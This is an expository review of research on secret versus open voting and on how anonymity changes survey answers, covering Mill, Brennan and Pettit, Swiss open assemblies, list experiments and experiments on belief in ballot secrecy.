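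The list of disclosed votes also overrepresented supporters. It named 18 supporters and 11 opponents, although opponents had cast 37 of the 72 votes. Someone who looked only at the names would conclude that 62 per cent supported the proposal, almost the same figure as in the public arm. The published totals correct that impression, but an institution that used the list to choose its leaders would still know much more about supporters than opponents.

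For threshold voting to work in the researchers' model, some people must abstain for ordinary reasons such as illness, travel or lack of interest. Otherwise a blank would reveal a stigmatised vote. At Berkeley, about a fifth abstained even when voting was anonymous. Where fewer people abstain, the researchers suggest choosing some voters at random to cast anonymous ballots, which would create more blanks. Fear of stigma must also be strong enough to distort an open vote, but not so strong that even a blank may seem dangerous. If it is that strong, the surest way to escape suspicion is to vote for the approved option and disclose it. Finally, people must care enough about voting for what they believe that they will not back the other side just to look right afterwards.

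The model also assumes so many voters that no single vote affects the totals, yet the researchers recommend the method for committees and boards. Suppose a committee of seven splits five to two and all five members of the majority disclose their votes. Everyone can then tell that the other two voted with the minority. Vermeule (2015), in *Open-Secret Voting*, earlier proposed a different hybrid, in which a group votes both openly and secretly in one procedure and so gets a second opinion from itself.

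### Voting as a public duty

Braghieri and colleagues treat the pressure of an audience as a source of error. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill argued that voters need that pressure. A vote gives power over other people, he wrote, so the voter holds it in trust for them and, like a juror, should not decide by his own wishes. If the vote were his own property, nobody could blame him for selling it. The people affected are therefore entitled to know how he votes. Mill suggests, for example, that a man's wife and daughters should know whether he votes for a candidate who supports letting married women own property.

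Mill accepted secret voting where powerful people could coerce voters, as in the late Roman republic. He believed this danger was fading in England. He even took the growth of bribery as evidence, since a man who is free to sell his vote is no longer simply obeying his landlord. He thought the greater danger was now the voter's own selfishness, which a secret ballot would free from "all sense of shame or responsibility". Parliament disagreed and introduced the secret ballot eleven years later.

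He also anticipated the objection that publicity breeds conformity. He thought publicity does most good to people who oppose the general opinion, because expecting to defend their position makes them find firm grounds for it. He argued that people seldom do what they expect to be blamed for unless they have thought about it and mean it. By this reasoning, the 24 Berkeley students who openly opposed the proposal probably had the most considered views, and the vote lost little when others dropped out. The experiment cannot test this because nobody measured how carefully the students had thought. But people also differ in how much they mind disapproval and how much it can hurt them, so someone with excellent reasons may keep quiet because their friends are all on the other side.

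The idea that voters owe the public an open vote still has some influence in small bodies. In 1981 a US federal court ordered a member of a University of Georgia committee to reveal how he had voted on a colleague's tenure. *The Secret Ballot and Prosocial Behavior* (Morton and Ou, 2015) reports that the court argued the vote mattered enough to the university that he should state his opinion publicly.

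### A modern proposal to unveil the vote

In their 1990 article *Unveiling the Vote*, Brennan and Pettit revived Mill's case with an argument about incentives. They distinguish a preference ideal of voting, in which people vote for the outcome they want, all things considered, from a judgement ideal, in which people vote for what they think is best for everyone. Supporters of the secret ballot usually assume that it achieves at least the preference ideal.

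Brennan and Pettit reply that in a large electorate it may achieve neither. They imagine a middle-class American in 1988 who would be $12,000 better off if George Bush beat Michael Dukakis for the presidency. On generous assumptions, his vote has one chance in 12,000 of deciding the election, so voting for Bush is worth one dollar to him. If his friends admire people who care about the poor, being able to tell them truthfully that he voted for Dukakis may well be worth more than that. He may therefore vote for Dukakis even though nobody sees his ballot.

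Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot. This example is a problem for that definition because the voter wants Bush to win but votes for Dukakis in secret. His friends cannot see his vote, but they can ask about it later, and he would rather not lie to them.

Brennan and Pettit would use voters' existing desire for approval to promote the judgement ideal. They want people to vote in a "discursively defensible" way, which means being able to argue that anyone in a similar position should vote the same way. A voter who has to explain himself needs a reason that his listeners can share, so he cannot simply say that a candidate suits him best.

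Brennan and Pettit propose a modest reform in which several voters would enter the polling station together, and supporters of candidate A might go to one booth and supporters of candidate B to another. Officials would keep no record of individual votes, but voters could not be sure that friends and associates would not find out how they voted. Brennan and Pettit would not let voters opt for secrecy, partly because many would choose it just to avoid having to defend themselves.

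They argue that bribery would be too expensive in a large electorate, and that laws, unions and public opinion now restrain employers and landlords. Where intimidation remains a serious threat, as it was in Northern Ireland at the time, they would keep the secret ballot. They admit that pressure from friends and colleagues might be unpleasant, but argue that people in a diverse society move among circles with different opinions, so no vote will please everyone and the best defence is a view they have worked out for themselves. In a footnote, they allow an exception for closed, homogeneous communities within such societies.

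The exception matters a great deal for conformity. A Berkeley student lives in a large and diverse state, but the people most likely to learn how the student voted are other Berkeley students, most of whom see the same side as the acceptable one. Brennan and Pettit's argument therefore depends on how much opinion varies among the people who find out how someone voted, and it may vary much less among them than in society as a whole.

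### Does an audience make voters less selfish?

In *Public Voting and Prosocial Behavior*, Morton and Ou tested Mill's claim in a laboratory with real money. Each group had ten students, six in a majority and four in a minority. In one version of the game, a victory for party A paid each majority member $25 and each minority member $5, while a victory for party B paid them $18 and $23 respectively. A majority member who voted for B was therefore helping to raise the group's total from $170 to $200, but would earn $7 less if B won. Students could abstain for free or pay $2 to vote, and a randomly drawn ballot decided the winner.

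The students wrote down their choices at the same time, so nobody could copy anyone else's. Under public voting, they then revealed their choices face to face. They could not talk to one another, which ruled out threats and bargains.

Majority members voted for party B, the unselfish option, 38 per cent of the time in public and about 12 per cent in secret. Public voting reduced party A's estimated chance of winning from 53 to 26 per cent.

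The result was very different in a second version, where a victory for B paid everyone the same $20 and cost each majority member only $5. Majority members voted for B just 6 per cent of the time under either method, although Morton and Ou had expected more generosity in this version, and the outcome hardly changed. In a follow-up, each student played this second version under both methods, and majority members voted unselfishly 4 per cent of the time in secret and 8 per cent in public.

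The 27-point effect is also based on very few people. Only two groups voted publicly in the main experiment, so the 38 per cent figure comes from twelve majority members who each made eight choices. To protect the students' privacy, the researchers did not link the choices to individuals. Their tests therefore could not adjust for how similar one person's choices tend to be, and probably overstate how certain the result is.

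Public voting raised turnout in the main experiment but lowered it at Berkeley. In the first version of the game, minority members abstained 42 per cent of the time when voting was secret and only 3 per cent when it was public. The vote that paid them best also helped the group most, so they had no reason to hide it. By contrast, the Berkeley students who stayed out of the public vote seem mostly to have held views that would have brought them disapproval.

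Some students appeared to want the restraint of voting in front of others. In the follow-up, the students decided by secret ballot which method to use in later rounds, and a third of the majority members chose public voting although it tended to favour the other party. Part of this was luck, since students leaned towards whichever method their own party had happened to win under. But even when party A had won 20 points more often under secret voting, more than a fifth of majority members chose to vote publicly.

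### Who is watching

In the laboratory, the researchers' payments determined which option was unselfish. The audience members were strangers with no common creed to enforce, and the option they would approve of was also the one that benefited the group most. Outside the laboratory, an audience may approve of generosity, party loyalty or a particular answer to a disputed moral question, and a voter who wants approval has the same reason to go along in each case. Public scrutiny can therefore restrain selfishness and suppress honest disagreement in the same vote, and an observer who sees only the open votes cannot tell how much of each has happened.

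Manin, in *Open Voting in General Elections*, argues that Mill wrongly assumed each voter would answer to the whole public. If a government published millions of votes, people would look up their friends, relatives, colleagues and neighbours rather than read them all or pick names at random. An open vote would therefore put each voter under the control of their own social circle, and Manin sees no reason to think that the people in it are less selfish, incompetent or malicious than the voter. He adds that candidates would consult the records, which would bring back the bargains and threats that the secret ballot made difficult.

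Brennan and Pettit also expect friends and associates to be the audience for an open vote, but they disagree with Manin about how those people would behave. They expect them to ask for reasons, while Manin expects them to enforce their own interests and prejudices. The Berkeley result fits Manin's account better, although those students faced a list of names, without the conversation that Brennan and Pettit hope for.

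Whether an audience helps may also depend on what voters know. In *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, Mattozzi and Nakaguma (2022) model members who want the right decision, have a personal stake in one option and care about seeming competent. Only some of them know the right answer. Public voting encourages these informed members to vote for it even against their own interest. But it also leads uninformed members to cast badly informed votes, because abstaining would look like ignorance. In the model, public voting leads to better decisions when personal stakes are large, and secret voting does when they are small. In a laboratory experiment, informed people with large stakes voted correctly more often in public, while uninformed people with small stakes abstained more often in secret. These results support Mill where members know the right answer and may be tempted to ignore it,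 but less so on questions like the one at Berkeley, where people disagree about the right answer.

### Voting by show of hands

Citizens in some 1,700 Swiss municipalities and more than 1,000 American ones still meet to vote openly, by a show of hands or a similar method. The Swiss canton of Glarus also decides cantonal policy this way. One Sunday morning each year, its citizens meet outdoors to debate and vote on ten to twenty questions, including taxes, schools and health care. They vote by secret ballot in elections and national referendums, so they have experience of both methods.

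In *Democracy Beyond Secrecy*, Mueller, Gerber and Schaub surveyed about 800 of these citizens online in 2016. Ninety-five per cent said nobody had ever pressed them to vote a particular way at the ballot box, and only slightly fewer said the same of the assembly. Fewer than 1 per cent reported frequent pressure under either method. The size of the crowd may help, because with two or three thousand people in the square, only those standing nearby can see how someone votes.

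Thirty-eight per cent of respondents said someone had spoken to them about a vote they had cast, and 78 per cent of those viewed such conversations positively. This is close to what Brennan and Pettit hoped for. But one shopkeeper lost a customer because of how he had voted, and he now abstains at municipal meetings and stands away from his neighbours at the cantonal assembly.

These answers probably understate the pressure. The respondents were volunteers, and anyone who stays away from the assembly to avoid being seen was less likely to respond. Regular attenders and politically interested people were overrepresented. Usually 7 to 14 per cent of the electorate attends the assembly, compared with turnout of 30 to 40 per cent in ballot-box votes. The gap has causes other than pressure, since attending means standing outside for hours at a fixed time.

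Each survey respondent rated how likely they were to attend ten imaginary assemblies, which differed in the weather, who they would go with, the likely result and other details. Women were less willing to go alone or with workmates than with friends, especially when they expected their side to lose. Mueller and colleagues think that some women may want to avoid justifying an unpopular vote, but they also found that women were more likely to value the assembly as a social occasion.

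A show of hands also gives voters information about what others think. About a quarter of respondents said they had at least occasionally looked at how others were voting before raising their own hand. Half of those aged 18 to 25 had done so, as had a third of women and a fifth of men. People who found politics hard to understand did it more often, which suggests that many wanted guidance as well as to avoid disapproval. A secret ballot would remove both this influence and the fear of disapproval, because it hides other people's votes as well as the voter's own.

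Strebel and el-Wakil's *The Effect of Open Voting on Local Democracy* compared the results of 1,477 Swiss votes since 1999 on whether a municipality should take part in a merger. Citizens made 452 of these decisions openly in town meetings and most of the others by secret ballot. The open votes were less close, matched local leaders' proposals more often, and drew fewer voters.

Strebel and el-Wakil suspect that conformity explains some of this and advise against open voting on divisive questions. Their comparison avoids the main weakness of the Glarus survey because it does not rely on people to recognise or admit that they gave in to pressure. However, municipalities did not receive their voting method at random, and those that hold town meetings may have had less disagreement to begin with. Leaders can also try to persuade people at a meeting, and opponents who expect to lose may stay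 at home. A secret vote at the end of the same meetings would help separate persuasion from pressure, since the same people would hear the same debate without seeing how others voted.

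## What anonymity changes in survey answers

The Berkeley researchers could measure the effect of publicity because they also held an anonymous vote on the same question. Pollsters who ask about drug use, prejudice or the president rarely have such a comparison. They usually get one answer from each person and cannot tell which answers are true. Social desirability bias is the survey error that arises when people give answers they expect others to approve of. Krumpal (2011) explains in *Determinants of social desirability bias in sensitive surveys* that respondents underreport conduct society disapproves of and overreport conduct it admires.

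### Detecting misreporting

Researchers can often detect misreporting in a group without knowing who misreported. One way is to randomly assign people to answer anonymously or under their own names. If the two groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the conditions. A mode experiment uses the same logic but varies how people answer, for example aloud to an interviewer, on paper or on a computer.

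These experiments show that answers change, but not which answers are true. Researchers can sometimes check answers about behaviour against records, but there are usually no such records for opinions. In a national survey after the 1952 American presidential election, 74 per cent of respondents said they had voted, but official turnout was 63 per cent. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) cite this case in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, along with a review which found that 30 to 70 per cent of clinically confirmed drug users underreport their drug use. A mismatch doesn't always mean that someone lied, because people forget, and voters may be more willing than non-voters to answer surveys.

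### How a list experiment works

Judith Droitcour Miller's 1984 dissertation introduced a method, now usually called the list experiment, that needs no records. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people would object to a neighbour of another religion. They randomly divide the respondents into two groups. Each person in the control group sees four harmless statements and reports how many are true of them, but not which ones. The other group sees the same four statements plus the sensitive one, and also reports only a number.

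If the control group averages 1.9 and the other group 2.2, the sensitive statement must account for the difference of 0.3, because people were assigned to the groups at random and the harmless statements should add about 1.9 to both averages. This means about 30 per cent of people hold the view. If only 20 per cent admit it when asked directly, their answers understate the true figure by 10 percentage points.

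The researcher learns the group's average but not most people's individual answers. But someone who sees five statements and answers "five" has admitted the sensitive one, and someone who answers "none" has denied it. Researchers therefore try to include some harmless statements that are true of most people and some that are true of few.

Interviewers in Kenya used a list experiment to study vote buying in the 2007 elections. The control group heard a list of four campaign experiences, such as politicians putting up posters nearby. A second group also heard "You received money from a party or politician", and a third group instead heard an added item about voting for a party or politician because of money. When Blair and colleagues reanalysed the data, the list and the direct question gave similar figures for receiving money, but the list gave a clearly higher figure for voting because of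 it. Kenyans seem to have been willing to say that they had taken money but not that it had influenced their vote.

Such estimates are also rough. Based on the published counts, about 20 per cent of people received money and about 23 per cent voted a certain way because of it, which is impossible because everyone in the second group must also be in the first. Each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, which is more than enough to explain the contradiction.

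The method also assumes that people count honestly and that the extra statement does not change how they answer the others. Careless answers can break the first assumption. People who pick a number at random will average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five. If a tenth of respondents do this, the estimate will be 5 per cent for a behaviour that nobody engages in. Blair and colleagues report that 160 of the 166 list experiments with enough data passed a statistical test of the second assumption, though researchers may have left some failed experiments unpublished.

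### The cost in precision

A list experiment hides individual answers by mixing them with irrelevant information, which makes the estimate less precise. If N people take part and half of them see the longer list, the variance of the estimate is roughly

[π(1 − π) + 4V + 4C] / N.

Here π is the true share of people with the sensitive trait, V is the variance of the number of harmless items that apply to each person, and C is the covariance between that number and the sensitive trait. An unbiased direct question has only the first term, π(1 − π), which is at most 0.25. In past list experiments V averaged 0.75, so the harmless items alone add 4 × 0.75 = 3.

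Blair and colleagues calculate that, with 2,000 respondents and a true share of one half, the standard error is 1.10 percentage points for a direct question with a ten-point bias and 4.09 points for a list experiment. The list experiment's variance is about 14 times as large, so it would need about 28,000 respondents to match the direct question's precision.

Suppose 2,000 people in the invented example had taken part in the list experiment and another 2,000 had answered directly. The margin of error on the ten-point bias would be about eight points, so the real bias could be anywhere from 2 to 18 points.

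Asking directly can therefore give a better estimate than a list experiment, even when the answers are biased. With 1,000 respondents, the direct question is usually more accurate unless its bias exceeds about 5.5 points. With 2,000, that threshold falls to about 4 points. Of the 264 list experiments that Blair and colleagues analysed, 98 were so small that asking directly would probably have been more accurate. Only 59 were large enough both to improve the estimate and to detect a bias reliably.

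Researchers can reduce the noise in a list experiment by giving everyone two lists and adding the sensitive item to only one of them, which halves the variance. Randomised response, in which chance partly determines each answer, similarly reduces precision.

### Names, screens and promises

In an experiment reported in *Social desirability, anonymity, and Internet-based questionnaires*, Joinson (1999) had participants answer questionnaires on the web or on paper, either anonymously or not. The questionnaires measured self-consciousness, social anxiety, self-esteem and social desirability, which is how far people describe themselves in an approved way. Social desirability scores were lower when people were anonymous, and lower on the web than on paper. The anonymous web group had the lowest scores and the identifiable paper group the highest.

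Anonymous participants also reported less social anxiety and higher self-esteem. Greater honesty alone doesn't easily explain this, because someone trying to impress a researcher would presumably claim to be calm and confident. People who give their names may feel they should be modest. Or they may actually feel more anxious while answering, in which case anonymity changes the feeling that the questionnaire measures.

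Later research found smaller and less consistent effects of computers. A 1999 meta-analysis by Richman and colleagues, which combined 673 effects from 61 studies, found little overall difference between computer and paper questionnaires. People gave less flattering answers on a computer if they were alone. The analysis mainly covered personality and social desirability scales, where an honest answer usually does the respondent little harm.

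*Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) covers more sensitive matters. It combines 460 comparisons involving 125,672 people, who answered questions about drugs, sex, crime or abuse on paper or on a computer. Most of the studies assigned people to paper or computer at random, and in the rest each person used both. Overall, the share of people who reported a sensitive behaviour was 1.19 times as high on a computer as on paper, so if 10 per cent admitted something on paper, about 12 per cent would admit it on a computer.

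The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behaviour and 1.17 for alcohol, tobacco and drugs. The ratios for crime (1.14) and for abuse and other victimisation (1.07) did not differ reliably from 1. In the American studies, the difference was larger for the most sensitive behaviours, such as heroin use, than for milder ones such as smoking. It was also larger when people answered alone, with a predicted ratio of 1.61 for a survey in 2008, compared with 1.18 when they answered in a group.

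All these surveys were anonymous, both on paper and on screen, so anonymity in the strict sense cannot explain the difference. In one study that Gnambs and Kaspar discuss, people felt equally anonymous on paper and on a computer, but thought the computer more private because others were less likely to see their answers. A pupil filling in an unsigned form at school may worry more about the pupil at the next desk than about the researchers. But the effect was larger among people who answered alone, which fits this explanation only if paper still felt exposed to them, perhaps because someone would later collect it.

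The computer's advantage also changed over time. In the American studies, the predicted ratio fell from 1.25 in 1995 to 1.08 in 2000, then rose to 1.19 in 2005. Gnambs and Kaspar suggest that computers may at first have made a survey seem more important and legitimate, and that this effect wore off as computers became familiar. The newest survey dates from 2010, so these figures are a poor guide to how private a screen feels to people now.

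Removing the interviewer seems to change answers somewhat more than replacing paper with a computer. In seven earlier studies of illegal drug use, people who filled in the questionnaire themselves reported more use than people who answered an interviewer, by a median factor of 1.3.

Promises of confidentiality have a weaker effect. *Confidentiality assurances and response*, a meta-analysis of experiments, found that stronger promises generally did not improve the response to surveys. They did help when the questions were sensitive, and this small effect held up when the analysis allowed for other differences between the studies. This is what one would expect if most people have nothing to hide in most surveys.

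### What people conceal, topic by topic

A list experiment hides most answers from everyone, including the researcher, so comparing it with a direct question gives an estimate of how much people hold back. Blair and colleagues made this comparison for 264 experiments from 92 papers. A positive number in the table means that people claimed something more often when asked directly than the list experiment suggested.

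| Topic | Error that researchers expected | Direct minus list (points) | 95% interval | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for an authoritarian regime | Overreporting | +14 | +7 to +21 | 21 |
| Opposition to an authoritarian regime | Underreporting | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
| Vote buying | Underreporting | −8 | −13 to −4 | 19 |
| Turning out to vote | Overreporting | +7 | −1 to +14 | 10 |
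| Racial prejudice | Underreporting | +4 | −2 to +9 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Underreporting | −1 | −7 to +4 | 12 |
| Prejudice against gay people | Underreporting | −1 | −8 to +6 | 16 |
| Favourable views of gay people | Overreporting | −2 | −19 to +14 | 5 |

The largest bias is in answers about support for authoritarian governments, where an honest answer may lead to harassment or prison. This bias also varies widely from place to place. Blair and colleagues estimate that the overstatement of support would fall between 5 and 24 points for half of such questions. These results fit Kuran's argument that dictators look more popular than they are.

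The researchers were surprised to find hardly any sign that people concealed prejudice. Respondents may have meant what they said, or they may not have trusted the list to protect them. Some may also have exaggerated their prejudice, since people flaunt racist views in some circles, and this could offset concealment by others in the average. The experiments are also too imprecise to rule out a modest bias. Blair and colleagues cautiously conclude that, for most topics, the average bias is unlikely to be as large as 10 or 15 points.

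For turnout, the list experiments suggest a bias of 7 points, but their results are also consistent with no bias. Record checks show that clearly more people say they voted than did, so Blair and colleagues think much of the excess comes from faulty memory. A list experiment cannot correct that, because people who wrongly remember voting will sincerely include it in their count.

### Swiss voters at the ballot box and on the telephone

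Switzerland offers a rare chance to compare survey answers with secret votes on the same questions. Citizens vote on national policy several times a year. In the two or three weeks after each vote, a research institute telephones about 1,000 eligible voters, tells them the survey is anonymous, and asks how they voted. The survey offers a different kind of privacy from the ballot, because respondents have to tell their choice to a stranger who has just called their number.

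Funk (2015), in *How Accurate Are Surveyed Preferences for Public Policies*, compared survey answers with official results for 184 votes held between 1987 and 2007. The share of people who said they had voted yes differed from the official share by 4.7 percentage points on average. In about a third of the votes, the gap was larger than sampling error could plausibly explain. The largest gap was for a proposal to improve conditions for working mothers, which 72 per cent of respondents said they had supported but which won 55 per cent of the actual vote.

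The gap between survey answers and votes varied widely by topic. The survey overstated support by 12 points for proposals to make immigration easier, by 8.5 for two proposals on gay couples' rights and teenagers' sexual freedom, and by 6.7 for gender equality. It understated support for restricting immigration by 5.1 points. Funk found no significant gap on health, the retirement age, federal finances or direct democracy. Respondents leaned towards the left-wing party's position more than voters had. When that party recommended a yes, the survey overstated the yes vote by 3.2 points, and when it recommended a no, the survey understated it by 1.7.

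People who voted against the approved position may have lied about it or declined to take part in the survey. Fewer than half of the people contacted agreed to answer. The lean to the left remained after Funk adjusted the samples for age, religion, education and even the party people said they favoured, but no adjustment can account for private opinions that nobody recorded.

Funk's best evidence that respondents lied comes from votes held on the same day, because the same people answered about all of them. If reluctant people had refused to take part, their absence should have affected all of that day's results. The lean instead appeared only for votes that respondents considered important for the country, where an unpopular position would presumably be more embarrassing. However, the difference between important and less important votes was not statistically significant in this comparison.

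Respondents also seem to have shifted their answers towards the winning side, since they already knew the result when they were interviewed by telephone. In a 2013 draft, Funk found that people whose favourite party had recommended a no vote were 23 percentage points more likely to report voting yes if the proposal had passed. Part of this difference is circular, because voters who ignore their party's advice help proposals pass. A smaller effect remained among proposals that had narrowly passed or failed. Some people may have wanted to agree with the majority, and others may have misremembered their vote once they knew the outcome.

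The survey was less accurate in small cantons than in large ones, and in German-speaking cantons than in French- or Italian-speaking ones. Funk suggests that people in close-knit communities are less used to expressing unpopular opinions. Since the interviewers were strangers, this would mean that people who are cautious within their own community stay cautious with outsiders out of habit.

Funk's results seem to conflict with the list experiments, which found almost no concealment of prejudice. This may be partly because the two methods measure different things. A list experiment compares two groups of people who agreed to take part, so anyone who refuses is missing from both. Funk compared respondents with all voters, so that gap includes the effect of refusals. American surveys on gay rights show a similar contrast. Polls before ballot measures overstated support, while a list experiment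 on same-sex marriage found no statistically significant bias. If the people with unpopular views are the ones who refuse, a better promise of anonymity during the interview will not reach them.

Funk's topics also differ from those of the list experiments. Someone can oppose an immigration proposal for reasons unrelated to prejudice and still expect an interviewer to think badly of them. The Swiss ballot is an imperfect measure of private preference, because voters have been able to vote by post since 1995 and may fill in their ballots at home in front of family.

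### Admitting to the use of AI

Surveys of how many people use AI in the same setting can differ by up to 40 percentage points. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, tested whether embarrassment might be a reason by asking 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. This is another indirect method, based on the idea that people will say about others what they would rather not say about themselves.

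The students' estimates of their peers' AI use were about 30 points higher than their reports of their own. Kale suggests that students do not want to seem dishonest or unable to do the work. But the Californian broadcaster KQED pointed out that they may also have overestimated how much their peers use AI. Students hear about AI use from the classmates who use it most and may not notice those who never mention it. The 30-point gap is therefore better read as an upper limit on underreporting, provided students did not also understate their peers' use.

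A list experiment avoids this problem because each person answers only about their own conduct. Nguyen and Goto (2024) used one in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* to study chatbot misuse among Vietnamese undergraduates.

AI systems can also conduct the interview, and people may tell them more than they would tell a person. In a 2014 experiment by Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, which Gnambs and Kaspar cite, participants' answers depended on whether they believed a human would observe them, not on whether one really did. An AI interviewer may therefore encourage honesty only if people do not expect an employee to read the transcript.

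### Where anonymity matters

The size of the effect depends on what people think will happen if they answer honestly. In Blair and colleagues' account, bias arises only if four conditions all hold: the respondent has some person or organisation in mind, thinks it could at least roughly infer the answer, believes it prefers a particular answer, and expects some negative consequence from giving a different one. Anonymity weakens the second condition, so there is no bias for it to correct if any of the others is missing.

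This explains much of the variation between topics. A citizen under a dictatorship may believe that all four conditions hold, and the bias there is large. In the Swiss surveys, few people would think an interviewer cared how they had voted on the retirement age, and the answers were accurate. A paid rater of chatbot answers could easily meet all four conditions. But for most pairs of answers, the company's guidelines may not clearly favour either answer, in which case hiding the rater's name should change little.

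Even fully anonymous answers can be wrong, because respondents may also care how they judge themselves. Someone who cannot admit to themselves that they are prejudiced will not count a statement expressing that prejudice in a list experiment either. Gnambs and Kaspar note that surveys have put the share of smokers up to nine percentage points lower than biological tests do.

Most of this research assumes that when people admit to more, they are telling more of the truth. The few studies that checked answers against records or biological tests mostly support this assumption. In one, university records showed that students who answered on the web concealed bad grades less often than those who answered by telephone. In another, people's answers about drug use agreed better with biological tests when they answered on a computer rather than on paper.

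The assumption can fail because anonymity also removes a reason to answer carefully. Lelkes and colleagues found that it could increase admissions while making answers less accurate. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 10,000 have used heroin. In a survey with names, 50 of them admit it and nobody else claims to have used it. In an anonymous survey, 80 of them admit it, but 1 per cent of the other 9,900 also tick the box, as a joke or by mistake. The anonymous survey then counts 179 users. More of the real users have answered honestly, but the total is 79 too high, while the total from the survey with names was 50 too low. The risk is greatest for rare behaviours, because the people who could make a false admission greatly outnumber those who could make a true one.

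## Doubts about promised anonymity

Secrecy can relieve conformity pressure only if people believe in it, and a law or a promise may not convince them. Most American states have had a secret ballot for more than a century, yet a large minority of Americans think somebody could find out how they voted.

### Americans who doubt the secret ballot

Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2012) found in *Is There a Secret Ballot?* that 25 per cent of respondents in a national survey around the 2008 presidential election did not believe their votes stayed secret. More than 70 per cent said they told other people how they voted, so many of those who trusted the ballot gave up its protection afterwards. Like Brennan and Pettit's imaginary voter, they may have expected friends to ask about their secret vote.

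In a sample of 804 people, social forces appeared to have more influence on the votes of those who doubted the ballot's secrecy, but the evidence is uneven. Belief in secrecy was significantly related to how people in union households voted, but the similar pattern among people who identified with a party could have arisen by chance. The researchers allowed for respondents' policy views, so the result does not simply reflect different politics among the doubters. But someone who is close to their union may both vote as it recommends and assume that its officials would find out, without that assumption affecting the vote.

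A later survey asked in more detail how people thought their votes might become known. *The voting experience and beliefs about ballot secrecy* (Dowling, Doherty and colleagues, 2019) analysed answers from 2,876 American adults in December 2010, a month after the congressional elections.

| Answer | Who answered | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| My choices are not kept secret | Everyone | 12 |
| Politicians, union officials or employers could find out without much difficulty | Everyone | 36 |
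| Elected officials can look up how I voted | In-person voters | 36 |
| Elected officials can look up how I voted | Postal voters | 42 |
| My ballot carried something that could identify it as mine | In-person voters | 11 |
| There was no curtain or screen where I voted | In-person voters | 22 |

The wording of the first two questions largely explains why one produced three times as much doubt as the other. The researchers first asked whether people's choices are kept secret or might come out without their permission, which many people can answer from what they know of the rules. For the second question, they stated that the law requires secrecy, then asked how hard it would be for politicians, union officials or employers to find out anyway. Someone can know the rule and still think that powerful people could get round it. The second question is more useful for studying conformity because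 it concerns people who might punish a vote.

In 2008, 25 per cent doubted the ballot's secrecy, but in 2010 only 12 per cent did, which is harder to explain. Differences in the wording or in the people who took part seem more likely than a real fall in doubt, because answers to the question about politicians, unions and employers hardly changed. The share who saw little difficulty was 37 per cent in 2005, 40 per cent in 2008 and 41 per cent in another survey in 2010.

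People who had never voted had the most doubts. Half of them thought that officials look up people's votes, and nearly 60 per cent either expected a ballot to carry identifying information or did not know. The sample included only 121 of these people, so the figures are rough. Among people who had voted before, those who skipped the 2010 election had more doubts than those who took part. Voters who had used an electronic ballot were about ten percentage points more likely than users of paper ballots to think that officials could look up their choices.

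Some answers describe actual experiences. More than a fifth of in-person voters said that someone walking by could have seen their choices. Leaving names off postal ballots does little to hide a vote from someone in the same room, such as a spouse, and 23 per cent of postal voters had company while they filled in the ballot. More than 6 per cent showed it to someone afterwards.

### Changing beliefs without changing the ballot

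People who don't vote may cite doubts about secrecy as an excuse, so a survey alone cannot show that these doubts affect what people do. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2011), in *Do Perceptions of Ballot Secrecy Influence Turnout?*, tested whether they do with an experiment in Connecticut. Registered voters received letters from the Secretary of State, whose office runs the state's elections, in the last few days before the November 2010 election.

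One letter explained that poll workers record who voted but not how, and that nobody can match a ballot to a name. Another explained that poll workers may not ask about anyone's choice and that the law bans campaigning in or near the polling place. A third made both points. Some people received a placebo letter on the same letterhead, which reminded them of the election but did not mention secrecy, and a large control group received nothing. The researchers then checked official records to see who had voted.

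| Group | Turnout with no letter (%) | Effect of the secrecy letters (points) | Effect of the placebo letters (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered after the 2004 election, never voted | 17.0 | +2.8 to +4.1 | −0.7 to −0.2 |
| Registered earlier, never voted | 13.2 | +0.2 to +4.3 | −3.1 to +1.1 |
| Had voted before | 62.6 | +0.1 to +1.2 | +2.4 |

Among recently registered people with no record of voting, average turnout was 20.4 per cent with a secrecy letter, a fifth higher than without one. The placebo letters had no such effect, and turnout was 3.9 percentage points higher with the secrecy letters than with the placebo letters (confidence interval 1.3 to 6.5). The secrecy letters had no clear effect on people who had voted before, which fits the survey, since those people had already seen how voting works. Too few letters went to the people who had registered earlier to give a reliable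 result for them.

Connecticut's ballot was equally secret for everyone in the experiment, so any difference in turnout must come from what people knew or felt about it. But the researchers did not ask recipients what they believed, and the letter about intimidation raised turnout at least as much as the one about anonymity. Some people may have worried more about an awkward conversation in the queue than about someone tracing their vote. Two other letters, which appealed to civic duty, raised turnout among the same recent registrants by about one percentage point. The secrecy letters raised it by more, but chance could explain the difference.

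The effect was smaller when the reassurance came from a private organisation. *Nongovernmental Campaign Communication Providing Ballot Secrecy Assurances Increases Turnout* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2017) analysed a mailing to recently registered non-voters in six states before the 2014 election. The experiment included about 282,000 people, in households with at least one member under 55. Letters about ballot secrecy raised turnout by about one percentage point, but the researchers could not distinguish this from the effect of a more standard appeal. A smaller experiment with older people found no effect.

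People may trust a private group less than the state on this subject, but the year, the states and the letters also differed. The private group's letters warned recipients that someone might call them after the election to discuss their experience at the polls. The warning was meant to encourage them to vote, but it seems at odds with a promise of privacy.

The Connecticut researchers describe an experiment by Christian Grose and Carrie Russell that took the opposite approach. Before the Iowa caucuses, local party meetings where people vote in front of their neighbours, Grose and Russell told some people that their vote would not be secret. Others received the same message without that information, though it still mentioned that friends and neighbours would be there. Turnout was about 22 percentage points lower among those who had read that the vote was not secret, even though the meetings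 were equally public for both groups. The comparison involved only 232 people, so the true effect could be much smaller.

The arrangement of a polling place can also affect whether voters believe their choices are secret. Dowling and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Christopher Karpowitz and others tested procedures that gave voters more privacy. Voters then felt more confident that their choices were secret, and most of this effect came from people whose party was in the local minority. Like the Berkeley students who opposed the popular side, these voters have the most to lose if their neighbours find out.

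Most of these experiments measured whether people voted or how safe they felt. The evidence that doubt changes which candidate people choose is weaker, because it rests mainly on the comparison of believers and doubters in 2008.

### When reassurance makes people suspicious

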